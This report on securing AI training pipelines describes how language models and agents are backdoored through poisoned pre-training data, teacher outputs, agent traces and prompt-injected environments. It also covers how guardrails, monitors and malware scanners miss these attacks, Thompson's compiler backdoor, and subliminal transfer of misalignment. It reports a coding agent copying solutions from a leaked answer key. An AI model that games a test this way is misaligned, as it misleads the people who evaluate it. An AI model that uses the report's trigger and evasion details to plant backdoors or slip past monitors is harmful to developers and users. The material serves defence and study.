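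It survived in the largest model, where the attack success rate was 92.7% when a request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name. The rate was 51.9% in the middle model and 13.1% in the smallest. These figures count a request as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so they overstate the risk of any one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − p)^32, which reaches 92.7% when p is only about 8%. The true average per attempt could be higher, since the attack probably worked far more often on some requests than on others. Even an 8% success rate would be useful to an attacker who can reach many users.

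When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time in the largest model. An ordinary file path supplied by the victim's own request was more effective, which is a problem for defenders. The poisoned model also scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues used in the earlier work. They also tried 0.0005%, or half a million tokens, and the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded. So an attacker can probably plant a harmful backdoor with a few hundred documents' worth of text, but shouldn't expect it to work reliably.

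Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the refusals in a fine-tuning set made models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. Clean preference training then deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues drew their preference data from the same public collection, but their backdoor hardly weakened. This is probably because the collection teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the first backdoor did but has little to do with the computer commands in the second. Clean data seems to help most when it covers the behaviour the attacker planted, but the developer doesn't know what that behaviour is.

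Neither group of experimenters used a model to rewrite the web pages before training, although many developers now do. Rewriting might remove a trigger or preserve it. The poison can also reach a student through the teacher, which is trained on its own web corpus.

### A poisoned teacher

In the scenario Liang and colleagues tested, the only fault is in the teacher's earlier training data, so even excellent access controls on the student's side can't prevent it.

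The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned. In three tests, the poison was a hostile opinion of a politician, a false value for the mathematical constant e, or praise for one technology company. In others, they used five known methods to plant backdoors that made the model obey harmful requests, turn negative or refuse to help. They then asked each poisoned teacher ordinary questions and counted the answers that contained the poison.

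Most of the teacher models had learned the poisoned behavior well, and several backdoors worked almost every time the trigger appeared. But Liang and colleagues report that under 0.1% of the samples the teachers generated contained poison. Their detailed results show higher shares, up to 0.45% in all but one test and 1.10% in that one. By either figure, the student's training data contained less poison than the teacher's.

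The main reason is that ordinary questions seldom touch the poisoned topic. Liang and colleagues searched more than 4.3 million questions from three public datasets and found that at most 0.24% of those in any dataset were relevant. A backdoor is even more confined because it activates only when its trigger is present. Poisoning more of the teacher's training data, even 40% of it, wouldn't overcome this limit, because the student's developer would still ask about other things.

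This can't be the whole explanation, though. The 1.10% came from the false value of e, which the researchers tested on reasoning problems, almost none of which were about that constant. A teacher model may state a "fact" whenever it does mathematics, even when no one asks about it.

The protection also depends on the student's questions covering a broad range of topics. If a furniture shop asks a teacher 50,000 questions about furniture, poison related to furniture could appear in many of the answers. And if outsiders write the questions, as the shop's customers do, an attacker can include the topic or the trigger in them.

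Liang and colleagues then redesigned the poison to appear in answers to unrelated questions, and this version did spread. The most contagious variant appeared in 85.64% of generated samples for the political opinion, 62.38% for the false constant and 87.82% for the praise of a company. For backdoors, the share ranged from 22% to 79%. The teacher's training data was still only 2% poisoned, so the poison was many times more common in the teacher's output than in its training data.

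Students trained on these answers learned the behaviour, and Liang and colleagues describe their attack success rates as comparable to the teacher's. The researchers also trained a chain of five generations of models, each on the answers of the one before. The redesigned poison kept its effect through all five and in some cases grew stronger, while ordinary poison lost much of its effect after the first model.

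After the poison was redesigned to spread, backdoors that had made the teacher negative or unhelpful almost every time typically worked only about half the time. Mixing old and new poison restored the effect on the teacher, but Liang and colleagues don't guarantee the same effect on the student.

The redesigned poison is also easier to notice. In one sample, an opinion of Donald Trump appears in the middle of an email to an estate agent about gardens. When the researchers used a language model to blend the poison into the surrounding text, it spread less, to between 14% and 58% of answers. Even at 14%, someone who read twenty random answers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned answer. They would also have to recognise the poison, which is easy when it is a stray political remark but harder when it is one wrong number in a long calculation.

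An automatic check that looked for sudden jumps in perplexity within a training sample caught 87% of poisoned samples when the poison was at a random place, but only about 30% when it blended in. In both cases, the check also flagged 13.6% of clean samples.

The experiments apply to an attacker who can tamper with the teacher's training data but not the teacher itself. A dishonest reseller has an easier job because it can edit the teacher's answers before they reach the customer. The low figures for ordinary poison are a reason to worry less about a teacher trained on some bad web pages, but they don't measure the risk from a malicious supplier.

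### Poisoned agent traces

A student model trained on agent traces learns which actions to take as well as what to write. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways to poison an agent: supplying poisoned traces, publishing a base model that already has a backdoor, and tampering with the websites and tools that a teacher model uses while producing traces.

They tested each threat model on two benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service, where the agent uses tools to look up and change orders or flight bookings. WebArena has the agent carry out tasks on working copies of websites. The malicious action was always to send the user's details or goal to a server the attacker controlled. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent did this, and the task success rate is the share it completed properly.

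For the first threat model, the researchers put poisoned traces directly into the fine-tuning data. The τ-Bench set had about 4,000 clean examples from retail tasks. Forty poisoned examples had no effect and 80 had almost none, with an attack success rate of 1%. At 100, the rate jumped to 97%. The WebArena set had 45,000 examples, each a single step on a web page. Some attacks began to succeed at 225 poisoned examples, and the success rate reached 99% at 454.

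Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples on τ-Bench, the attack worked 47% of the time on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time on versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Natural-sounding phrases were much better triggers than random characters, as Hu and colleagues also found. With 200 poisoned examples on WebArena, the attack worked 98% of the time with a natural-sounding trigger and 8% of the time with random characters of similar length.

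There was little sign of the poisoning in the models' task success. On τ-Bench, the 7-billion-weight model completed 23% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning and 42% after fine-tuning on clean data. The poisoned versions completed between 35% and 39%. Boisvert and colleagues treat this as equal to the clean result, though there seems to be a small loss. But a developer wouldn't normally have a model fine-tuned on clean data for comparison, so they would see an improvement of more than 12 percentage points and have no reason to suspect the model.

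In the second threat model, a developer fine-tunes a poisoned base model on clean data. The researchers made the base model by poisoning a quarter or half of its training examples. On τ-Bench, the attack success rate was still above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, it remained at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned examples.

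Training on clean data leaves the agent's response to the trigger in place because the data doesn't contain the trigger. Training changes a model where its predictions are wrong on the examples it gets, and none of the clean examples shows the correct response to the trigger.

This result warrants some caution. Few attackers could supply half of someone's training set, although one who publishes a base model has full control over it. On τ-Bench, the main clean run also changed the weights in steps a tenth as large as those that had planted the backdoor, and made two passes through the data instead of five, so stronger clean training might have done more to remove it. The WebArena run didn't have this weakness, and the backdoor survived there too. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly under continued clean pre-training, so long training on varied text may remove a backdoor that a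 short fine-tuning run can't.

### A poisoned environment

Access controls are least suited to the third threat model, environment poisoning. The attacker changes a web page or a tool's output, and the developer's own teacher model then generates the poisoned trace.

The attack uses prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it and the model treats it as an instruction. The injected text was in a tool's reply on τ-Bench, and in parts of the page that the agent could read but a person would not see on WebArena. The teacher followed the instruction in producing 200 of about 4,000 traces on τ-Bench and 1,242 of about 54,000 steps on WebArena, which poisoned them.

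The WebArena pipeline had some quality control. Hundreds of copies of Llama-3.1-70B explored the sites in different roles. Another copy described the goal of each exploration, and another kept only the records that made sense. The 1,242 poisoned steps had passed both checks, which were designed to select useful behaviour rather than detect attacks.

A prompt injection normally affects only the task in which it appears, because the next task starts with the same weights and without the injected text. The effect lasts longer if the task is recorded and used for training. The trace stores the agent's input, including the injected text, along with its actions. Fine-tuning uses those actions as the correct outputs, so the student model becomes more likely to repeat them when given similar input. This applies in every later session, for every user and in every copy of the student. Deleting the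 injected text from the website does not change the student's behavior, and the next model can learn the same behavior from the stored traces.

Boisvert and colleagues measured how often the student models followed the injected instruction before and after fine-tuning. The rate rose from 17% to 100% of tasks on τ-Bench and from 41% to 92% on WebArena. Task success also rose, from 23% to 44% on τ-Bench and from under 1% to 16% on WebArena.

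The researchers tested the students with the same text that had fooled the teacher. The experiment therefore shows that training can turn an unreliable prompt injection into a reliable one. We can't tell from it whether the students also became easier to fool with other wording. The attacker still has to put the text in front of the finished agent, which is easy for someone who owns a website that the agent will visit.

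The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, but many developers add reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues doubt that it would help. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, an agent that leaks an address and then finishes still receives the full reward. Hu and colleagues' results fit this view, because reinforcement learning on clean tasks left their backdoor largely intact.

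### How the safeguards performed

Boisvert and colleagues also tested defences that a careful developer might buy or download. They first screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are classifiers trained to flag unsafe text. Each cell in the table gives a model's detection rate, followed by the share of clean items it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Supplied traces, WebArena | Supplied traces, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench |
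|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

AprielGuard had the only good result, finding 69.3% of the injected web steps with no false alarms, and a developer collecting web traces has good reason to run a similar tool. But it would still miss about 380 poisoned steps. That is between the 225 at which supplied traces began to have an effect and the 454 that made the attack almost certain to succeed, so the outcome is hard to predict.

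The same guardrail was little use on τ-Bench, where it would have flagged about 19 of the 200 poisoned traces and about 250 clean ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service records because they contained addresses and card details, which are normal in such records. Boisvert and colleagues also suspect that the injected instructions worked on some of the guardrails, as they had on the teacher.

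Two guardrails also monitored the finished agents and stopped a task if they detected something suspicious. In the tests with supplied traces, they lowered the attack success rate on WebArena from 100% to about 94% or 95% but didn't lower it on τ-Bench.

General-purpose models did better as judges, but their results were inconsistent. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on WebArena with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. The full GPT-5 caught fewer than 30% of malicious actions on either benchmark. These models date from 2025, and current ones may well be better judges. Sending data to a server is normal for an agent, so a judge has to know what the user asked for and what has happened so far to tell that a particular transfer was wrong.

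The researchers also tested a different kind of defence, Watch the Weights, on the poisoned base models. It compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find the main directions of change. It then measures how strongly the model's internal signals align with those directions on clean inputs, and raises an alarm when an input falls outside the normal range. It caught every attack, but it also raised an alarm on 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, so its alarms on WebArena did not distinguish attacks from harmless tasks.

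Boisvert and colleagues blame the examples used to define the normal range. On τ-Bench, most of these came from a general collection of tool use, so an ordinary airline booking looked abnormal. The method might work for a developer who has many clean examples of the agent's exact task, but that developer would have less need to collect traces from the open web.

### What to change

If an attack can arrive in content that the system is allowed to receive, the most useful controls limit what that content can do once it has been received. The best place to begin is the agent that records traces, because it reads text from unknown sources and its actions become training data.

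The developer should first limit what this agent can see. For many tasks, it can work on saved copies of websites instead of live ones. A saved copy doesn't change between visits, and staff can search it for injected text before and after the recording. The software can also remove page elements that a person wouldn't see. Removing them would have blocked the WebArena attack as the researchers ran it, but an attacker could switch to visible text, and this filter doesn't cover tool replies, which carried the τ-Bench attack. Saved copies also limit the variety of pages the agent sees. An agent that has seen only a few hundred approved pages will probably cope less well with the rest of the web, which is why *Marathoner* and similar projects let their teachers go online.

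The principle of least privilege also applies to the agent's tools. The researchers had given the WebArena agent an extra tool that could send any data to any address, and the attack relied on it. An agent that handles returns doesn't need one. The recording should also use invented customers and accounts that work only in the test system, so that a successful injection exposes no real customers.

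Systems should block outbound connections to any destination not on an explicit list, both while traces are being recorded and after launch. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted had to fetch a program from the attacker's server, so blocking that connection would have stopped it, however innocent the trigger looked. The list can also help to clean the data. A firewall logs any attempt by the agent to contact an unknown server in the middle of a furniture return, whereas a guardrail model has to infer from the wording whether the trace is malicious.

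The developer must then discard the whole trace. Blocking the connection prevents the leak, but the attempt is still in the trace and a student could learn from it. Cutting out only the injected text would be worse, because the student would see an agent try to send a customer's address for no visible reason and might learn to do it without any trigger.

Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker blocked by an outbound list could still have the agent delete records, change permissions, or email the data through a service the firm has approved. These actions need their own limits, such as a second approval or a cap on how many the agent can perform.

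A developer should treat every model output as outside input, even from its own models. The account that runs the teacher should write to a holding area and have no write access to the training store. A different account, controlled by different people, can move the data across after it passes the checks. This also keeps a compromised teacher from overwriting data that has already passed the checks.

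The holding area is a good place to limit how much any one source contributes. These experiments suggest that the limit should be a number of examples, not a percentage as developers tend to set it. If no website may supply more than 1% of the data, the limit is 40 examples in a dataset of 4,000 and 540 in a dataset of 54,000. Forty poisoned examples had no effect in the τ-Bench tests, but 454 were enough to take over the WebArena agent. No single number will suit every model and task. Because an attacker can spread the poison over many sites, the limit should apply to each owner where the developer can identify them.

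## Malware scanning and code review

The holding area is also a good place to run a malware scanner. A pipeline that uses generated data tends to load many downloaded models, including the teacher, the base model, and often several smaller models that grade or sort the data. Opening some kinds of model file can run code hidden inside it. Scanners deal with this threat fairly well, but they do almost nothing about harmful behaviour that a model has learned, and code review has much the same limitation.

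### How a model file can run a program

Every model file stores weights, and many formats also store the model's structure so that a user can restore everything with one command. Python, the language of most machine-learning work, can save objects in a general format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these instructions import and call functions. An attacker can use them to run system commands. The model may then load normally while the attacker's program runs with all the user's permissions. On a machine that runs a teacher model, that program could copy the weights, steal credentials or rewrite the teacher's answers.

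*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who monitored Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, for three months and found 91 malicious models and several malicious dataset scripts. Dataset scripts are small programs that load a dataset, so a download of training data can also contain executable code. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on the site and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Many of these were probably false alarms, given how Protect AI's scanner performed in the tests below.

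Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. ClamAV is a general malware scanner that relies on signatures. A pickle scanner lists the modules, or bundles of functions, that a pickle file would import, and flags those that a model shouldn't need. The companies Protect AI and JFrog supply scanners with rules for particular model formats. All of these scanners work best on known threats.

Weights-only formats avoid much of this guesswork. The safetensors format holds arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, and no instructions to run. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has a weights-only setting that still reads pickle files but accepts only arrays and simple values. The user then has to get the code that defines the model's structure from somewhere else. This is safe enough when the code comes from an established library. Digregorio and colleagues point out that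 if it comes from a stranger's repository, the risk moves from the weights file to the code.

### How the scanners did

Digregorio and colleagues concentrated on two tools advertised as restoring a complete model securely: the "safe mode" of the Keras framework, and Skops, a library for saving models made with scikit-learn. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker run any code they chose through a model file. In one, Keras accepted the name of an ordinary Python function where it should have required a layer of the model, and then called it. In another, safe mode had no effect on files in Keras's older format, and Keras gave no warning.

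The developers of both tools have fixed these flaws, but many users are slow to update. After Keras 3.9 brought important security fixes, people still downloaded releases from 2023 far more often than most newer ones. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a reliable security boundary, because "models are code".

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their six exploits to the site several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public. They added five Keras files for comparison. Some of the files contained a Lambda layer, a part of a Keras model that can hold arbitrary Python code. ClamAV reported no issue with any file, and the pickle scanner classed them all as "not a pickle", including one that was a pickle file. The table gives the other two scanners' results and the label Hugging Face showed to users, which is the most severe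 result from any scanner.

| File | Harmful? | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, a function in place of a layer | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, misuse of Keras's own functions | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras (older format), malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
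| Skops, two different exploits | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file with a Skops file name | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer, in both formats | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer, in both formats | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Of the seven harmful files, four were labelled "Unsafe", two were labelled "Safe" and one received no label. Two of the four harmless files were also labelled "Unsafe". Using several scanners helped, since Protect AI and JFrog each caught a file that the other had passed, but it also let a false alarm from either one determine the label.

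The Skops result is the most worrying because users saw the word "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported the format. The pickle scanner had a similar weakness because it relied on the file extension. It flagged a malicious pickle with a .pkl or .pt extension but passed the same file with a .skops or .keras extension.

The tests used eleven files, most of them built around newly found flaws, so they can't show how often the scanners miss malware in general. They also date from 2025, and the scanners may have improved since. But any scanner will encounter formats it can't read, so a site needs a label for files that nobody has checked.

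People do rely on such labels. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. Thirty-nine said that sites with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable. The sample was small and came partly from social media, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

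### Learned behaviour has no fixed signature

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) distinguishes model poisoning from malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file. It recommends malware scanning as the first line of defence against such code. A learned backdoor is part of the weights, so it runs no unauthorised program on loading, and saving the model in a weights-only format does not remove it.

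A signature works because copies of a malicious program share some sequence of bytes, but models can share a learned behaviour without sharing any such sequence. Suppose a developer trains two students on the same poisoned dataset, starting from different base models, and both learn to approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase. Each student's behaviour depends on a great many weights, whose values also depend on everything else that student has learned, so the two files have no telltale pattern in common. A little more training also changes most of a single student's weights, and developers often round weights to save memory, which rewrites the file but may leave the backdoor working. A scanner can block a known bad model by its file's checksum, but further training or rounding would change the checksum.

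A poisoned dataset is ordinary text. If one of the furniture shop's training examples grants a refund on a sofa bought 60 days ago, nothing in the bytes is suspicious, and only someone who knows the shop's rules can see the mistake. A teacher model will also word the same mistake differently from one answer to the next. Some poison has fixed wording, and the section on filtering and reading the training data covers keyword and word-frequency filters for it.

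*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an agent whose weights make it leak data. It argues that file scanners can't detect such behaviour even in principle, because a learned rule looks like any other ability until its trigger appears. This is true of scanners that only match patterns in a file, but other methods can find signs of a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft has built a tool that runs a model and searches for likely triggers, and its *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents could detect a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons. The section on testing the trained model covers such methods.

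Attackers can also hide ordinary malware in a model's weights. Digregorio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers hid entire malicious programs this way without degrading the model's performance. Such a program usually needs other code to extract and start it, so a reviewer who reads the loading code may catch it.

### What code review covers

A good reviewer can work out what a program does even if nobody has seen anything like it before. Reviewers should read the training script, the data loader that feeds examples into it, the filters, the teacher model's instructions, and the programs that grade its work. A short change to any of these can do a lot of damage. For example, it could make the data loader replace one answer in every 200, or make a filter run before the last data source has been added, leaving that source unchecked.

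*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports a fault found while testing coding agents. The test environment was supposed to hide the answer key but left it in the history of the agent's working folder, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it and copied the solutions. The same fault was in two published systems, and the developers of one confirmed the problem and the fix. If someone had been collecting the agent's traces to train a student model, the copied solutions would have passed every test, and the student could have learned to search for answer keys. A reviewer can prevent this by making sure the history is deleted before the agent starts.

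Review also has to cover the outside libraries that the pipeline depends on. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 18 November that two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework library contained malware. Both were on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programs get their libraries. The malware stole credentials for Azure and GitHub's automation services as soon as Python started, even if the training script never used the library. A reviewer who looks only at the developer's own code would see, at most, a changed version number.

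The main limit of code review is that the training script contains only the location of the data, not the data itself. The furniture shop's script might have 200 lines, one of which points to the 50,000 purchased answers. A reviewer can read the script in an hour. If the answers average 150 words, they total 7.5 million words, which would take about 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Checksums and digital signatures, covered in the section on recording where data came from, don't show what a model will learn from the file.

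The weekly training loop is even harder to review. Its script stays the same, so nobody submits a change for review, even though 6,000 new conversations alter the agent's behaviour each week.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading a system's source code isn't always enough to find a backdoor. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described planting one with a compiler. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into a binary, a file of instructions that a machine can run.

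Thompson began with a program that prints its own source code. This shows that code can contain everything needed to copy itself in full.

He then showed how a compiler can retain information that its source code no longer contains. Compilers for the C language are usually written in C, so each version has to be compiled by an earlier one. Suppose the programmers want the compiler to recognise `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it once. The new binary translates `\v` to 11, so they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself. The number no longer appears in the source, but each binary compiles it into the next. Thompson remarked that this was as close to a learning program as he had seen.

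Ken Thompson added code to a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and inserted a backdoor into it, so that login would accept either the user's password or one that Thompson knew. The backdoor did not appear in the login program's source code, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the addition.

He therefore added self-reproducing code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. Thompson compiled this version once, installed the binary, and removed both additions from the source. Anyone who then recompiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another compiler that put the backdoor into login, and a reviewer who read all the source code of both programs would not find it.

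People can check a compiler without writing their own. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", but taken literally, this would rule out nearly all computing, since hardly anyone writes their own compiler.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that uses a second compiler. Let A be the binary under suspicion, s its published source code, and T a compiler from a different origin. Writing X(s) for the binary that compiler X produces from s, the test is

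B = T(s)

C = B(s)

and then a check that C and A are identical, bit for bit.

The files A and B will normally differ, because T translates source code in its own way. But if A is clean, both are translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output when given the same input. A clean compiler of this kind also reproduces itself, so A(s) is A, and C should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, T should not insert it into B. C will then be clean and will differ from A.

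T only has to translate s correctly and be free of any backdoor that affects this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, which is much harder when they come from unrelated groups. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate backdoor.

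A match proves that the binary corresponds to the source, though the source itself could still be harmful. Reviewers can then read the source knowing that it describes the program they run, an assurance that Thompson's attack removes.

### Is a teacher like a compiler?

A teacher model that passes on a trait resembles Thompson's compiler in that a developer can read the training script and the teacher's answers, find nothing wrong, and still get a student with the trait. The closest parallel is the `\v` example, in which information missing from the readable source also passes from one generation to the next without anyone intending harm.

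The comparison holds less well for persistence. Thompson's backdoor copies itself completely every time, which would correspond to a g of 1 in the formula for the shop's weekly loop. Training passes on behavior less reliably. Ordinary poison faded along the chain of models that Liang and colleagues trained, and a trait may also weaken when a student learns from other data.

The larger difference is that nobody can use Wheeler's test on a student model. The test needs a process that gives identical output from identical input, and most large training runs don't. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and the second 4 is lost the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. Training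 spreads enormous numbers of such sums over many processors, which may not add them in the same order each time. Each update builds on the last, so tiny differences can grow until two runs end with different weights. Developers can make some runs exactly repeatable by fixing the random choices, the software, the hardware and the order of operations, but this usually slows training.

Exactly reproducing a training run would be worthwhile for a high-risk model. If a second team repeated the run on its own machines and got the same weights, that would be strong evidence that no intruder had altered the first run or its result. Matching weights would not be evidence about the teacher, because training on the same answers would give both students the same trait.

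To imitate Wheeler more closely, a developer could train a second student on answers from an unrelated teacher. The two students would differ in thousands of harmless ways, including their wording, knowledge and mistakes, so a difference between them wouldn't be evidence of anything. A compiler's correct output is determined by the source code, whereas a question put to a teacher can have many good answers. The developer can only compare how often each student shows a particular behavior, and has to know which behavior to look for.

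However, programs that remove duplicates, apply fixed filters or convert text to tokens can usually give the same output every time, as compilers can. A second team can rerun them on a separate machine and compare checksums. This would expose an intruder who had added examples after the filter, and it takes far less computation than repeating the training.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Roesner and Kohno tested a modern version of Thompson's attack against coding agents that improve themselves. These agents attempt practice programming tasks, study the results, and then edit their own tools or instructions, but their weights don't change. The attacker controls only the practice tasks.

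The tasks required code that fetches a web page over a secure connection. Such code normally checks the server's certificate to confirm the server's identity. The researchers gave all their test servers untrusted certificates, so only code that skipped the check could pass. They then gave the agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which skipping the check was unnecessary and unsafe.

Two of the three systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents, were vulnerable with their self-improvement instructions unchanged. In all five poisoned runs, the resulting agents skipped the check in 30 out of 30 solutions. After practice on clean tasks, agents never skipped it. The third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, has instructions that discourage changes aimed at particular tasks. The attack worked only after the researchers altered those instructions, and even then it succeeded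 with Qwen3.5-397B but failed with two other models. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, this attack therefore depends on the system's instructions and underlying model, which the attacker doesn't control.

Like Thompson's backdoor, the fault could survive a return to clean material. After further practice on clean tasks, an infected agent from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine still wrote unsafe code in 28 of 30 cases. A general security benchmark reduced this only to 27, while tasks that specifically penalised the fault reduced it to 8.

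SICA uses a form of code review in which three copies of a language model, each with different instructions, examine every proposed change, but they approved the unsafe ones. In the runs with Qwen, all three supported skipping the check everywhere, and their objections concerned complexity and testing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent labeled the practice a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it, but the reviewers' only requested change was simpler wording, and the unsafe instruction stayed.

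This failure was due more to the reviewers than to review as a method. In SICA and Hyperagents, the fault was a few lines of plain English in the agent's instructions, which a security engineer could have found and deleted. If a developer trained a student model on the agent's solutions, the student could learn to write the unsafe code without those lines, leaving the engineer no instruction to delete.

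### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

A coding agent's learned behaviour can lead it to run ordinary malware. In *Trained to betray*, an article Microsoft published on 12 November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how attackers can hijack coding agents through the later stages of training. They warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on the victim's machine. The model file may pass a malware scan because it contains only numbers, and the agent may then run the attacker's program itself. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a poisoned agent downloaded and ran such a program, which supports the warning.

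*SilentCall* (2026) considers an attacker who trains a coding agent and publishes its weights. A language model wrote roughly 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by issuing commands. Each conversation supplied two training examples, a harmless one with the system's date before 2026 and a poisoned one with the date in 2026. In the poisoned example, the assistant also issued a command that uploaded data to the attacker's storage.

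The added command was always the same, so anyone with the dataset could have found it with a text search. The victim, however, downloads only the weights and chooses the model for its benchmark scores. A developer who uses such a model as a teacher can still search its traces for unexpected commands, but this can reveal the added command only if the trigger was present when the teacher produced the traces. Here the trigger was the year, so traces recorded on a test system with an older date might look clean.

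### What to keep scanning and reviewing

- Scan every downloaded model, dataset and library before opening it, on a machine that has no credentials and can't write to the training store. If no scanner supports a file's format, treat the file as unchecked.
- Use weights-only formats where possible, take the model's code from an established library, and keep the software that loads models up to date.
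- Install libraries at exact, approved versions, and have someone review each update before it reaches a training machine.
- Review the code that generates, filters and grades data as carefully as the training script. Include the teacher's instructions and any instructions or tools that an agent has written for itself.
- Rerun repeatable data-processing steps on a separate machine and compare the checksums.
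- Scan whatever agents download while they work, and check the code they write before anyone runs it outside an isolated test system.

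## How traits pass through data unrelated to them

In the best-known case of subliminal learning, a teacher model that prefers owls generates lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too. Malware scanners and code review can't detect this, and the researchers who read through such data found nothing unusual.

### The owl experiments

Cloud, Le and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the full version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. They made each teacher by fine-tuning an existing model or giving it a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. The teacher continued lists of numbers, and a filter discarded any answer that didn't match a strict format. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original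 model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it many differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The control was needed because training on thousands of number lists might by itself have changed the student's answers.

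A liking for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues also tested a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still produced harmful answers. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer and whose reasoning looked harmless. The misaligned teacher's student still became misaligned, while the students of well-behaved teachers did not. Many developers filter a teacher's solutions in a similar way.

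Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed hints of the trait. They asked language models to classify the data, and they also put examples into a model's input instead of training on them. Neither method reliably revealed the trait, and reading many examples by hand didn't help.

The same data has little effect on a different model, which is the best evidence that the number lists contain no readable reference to owls. Any competent model should have picked up such a reference. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most of the OpenAI models tested. It did work between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. A developer therefore has to know which weights a model descends from, and its name may not reveal this.

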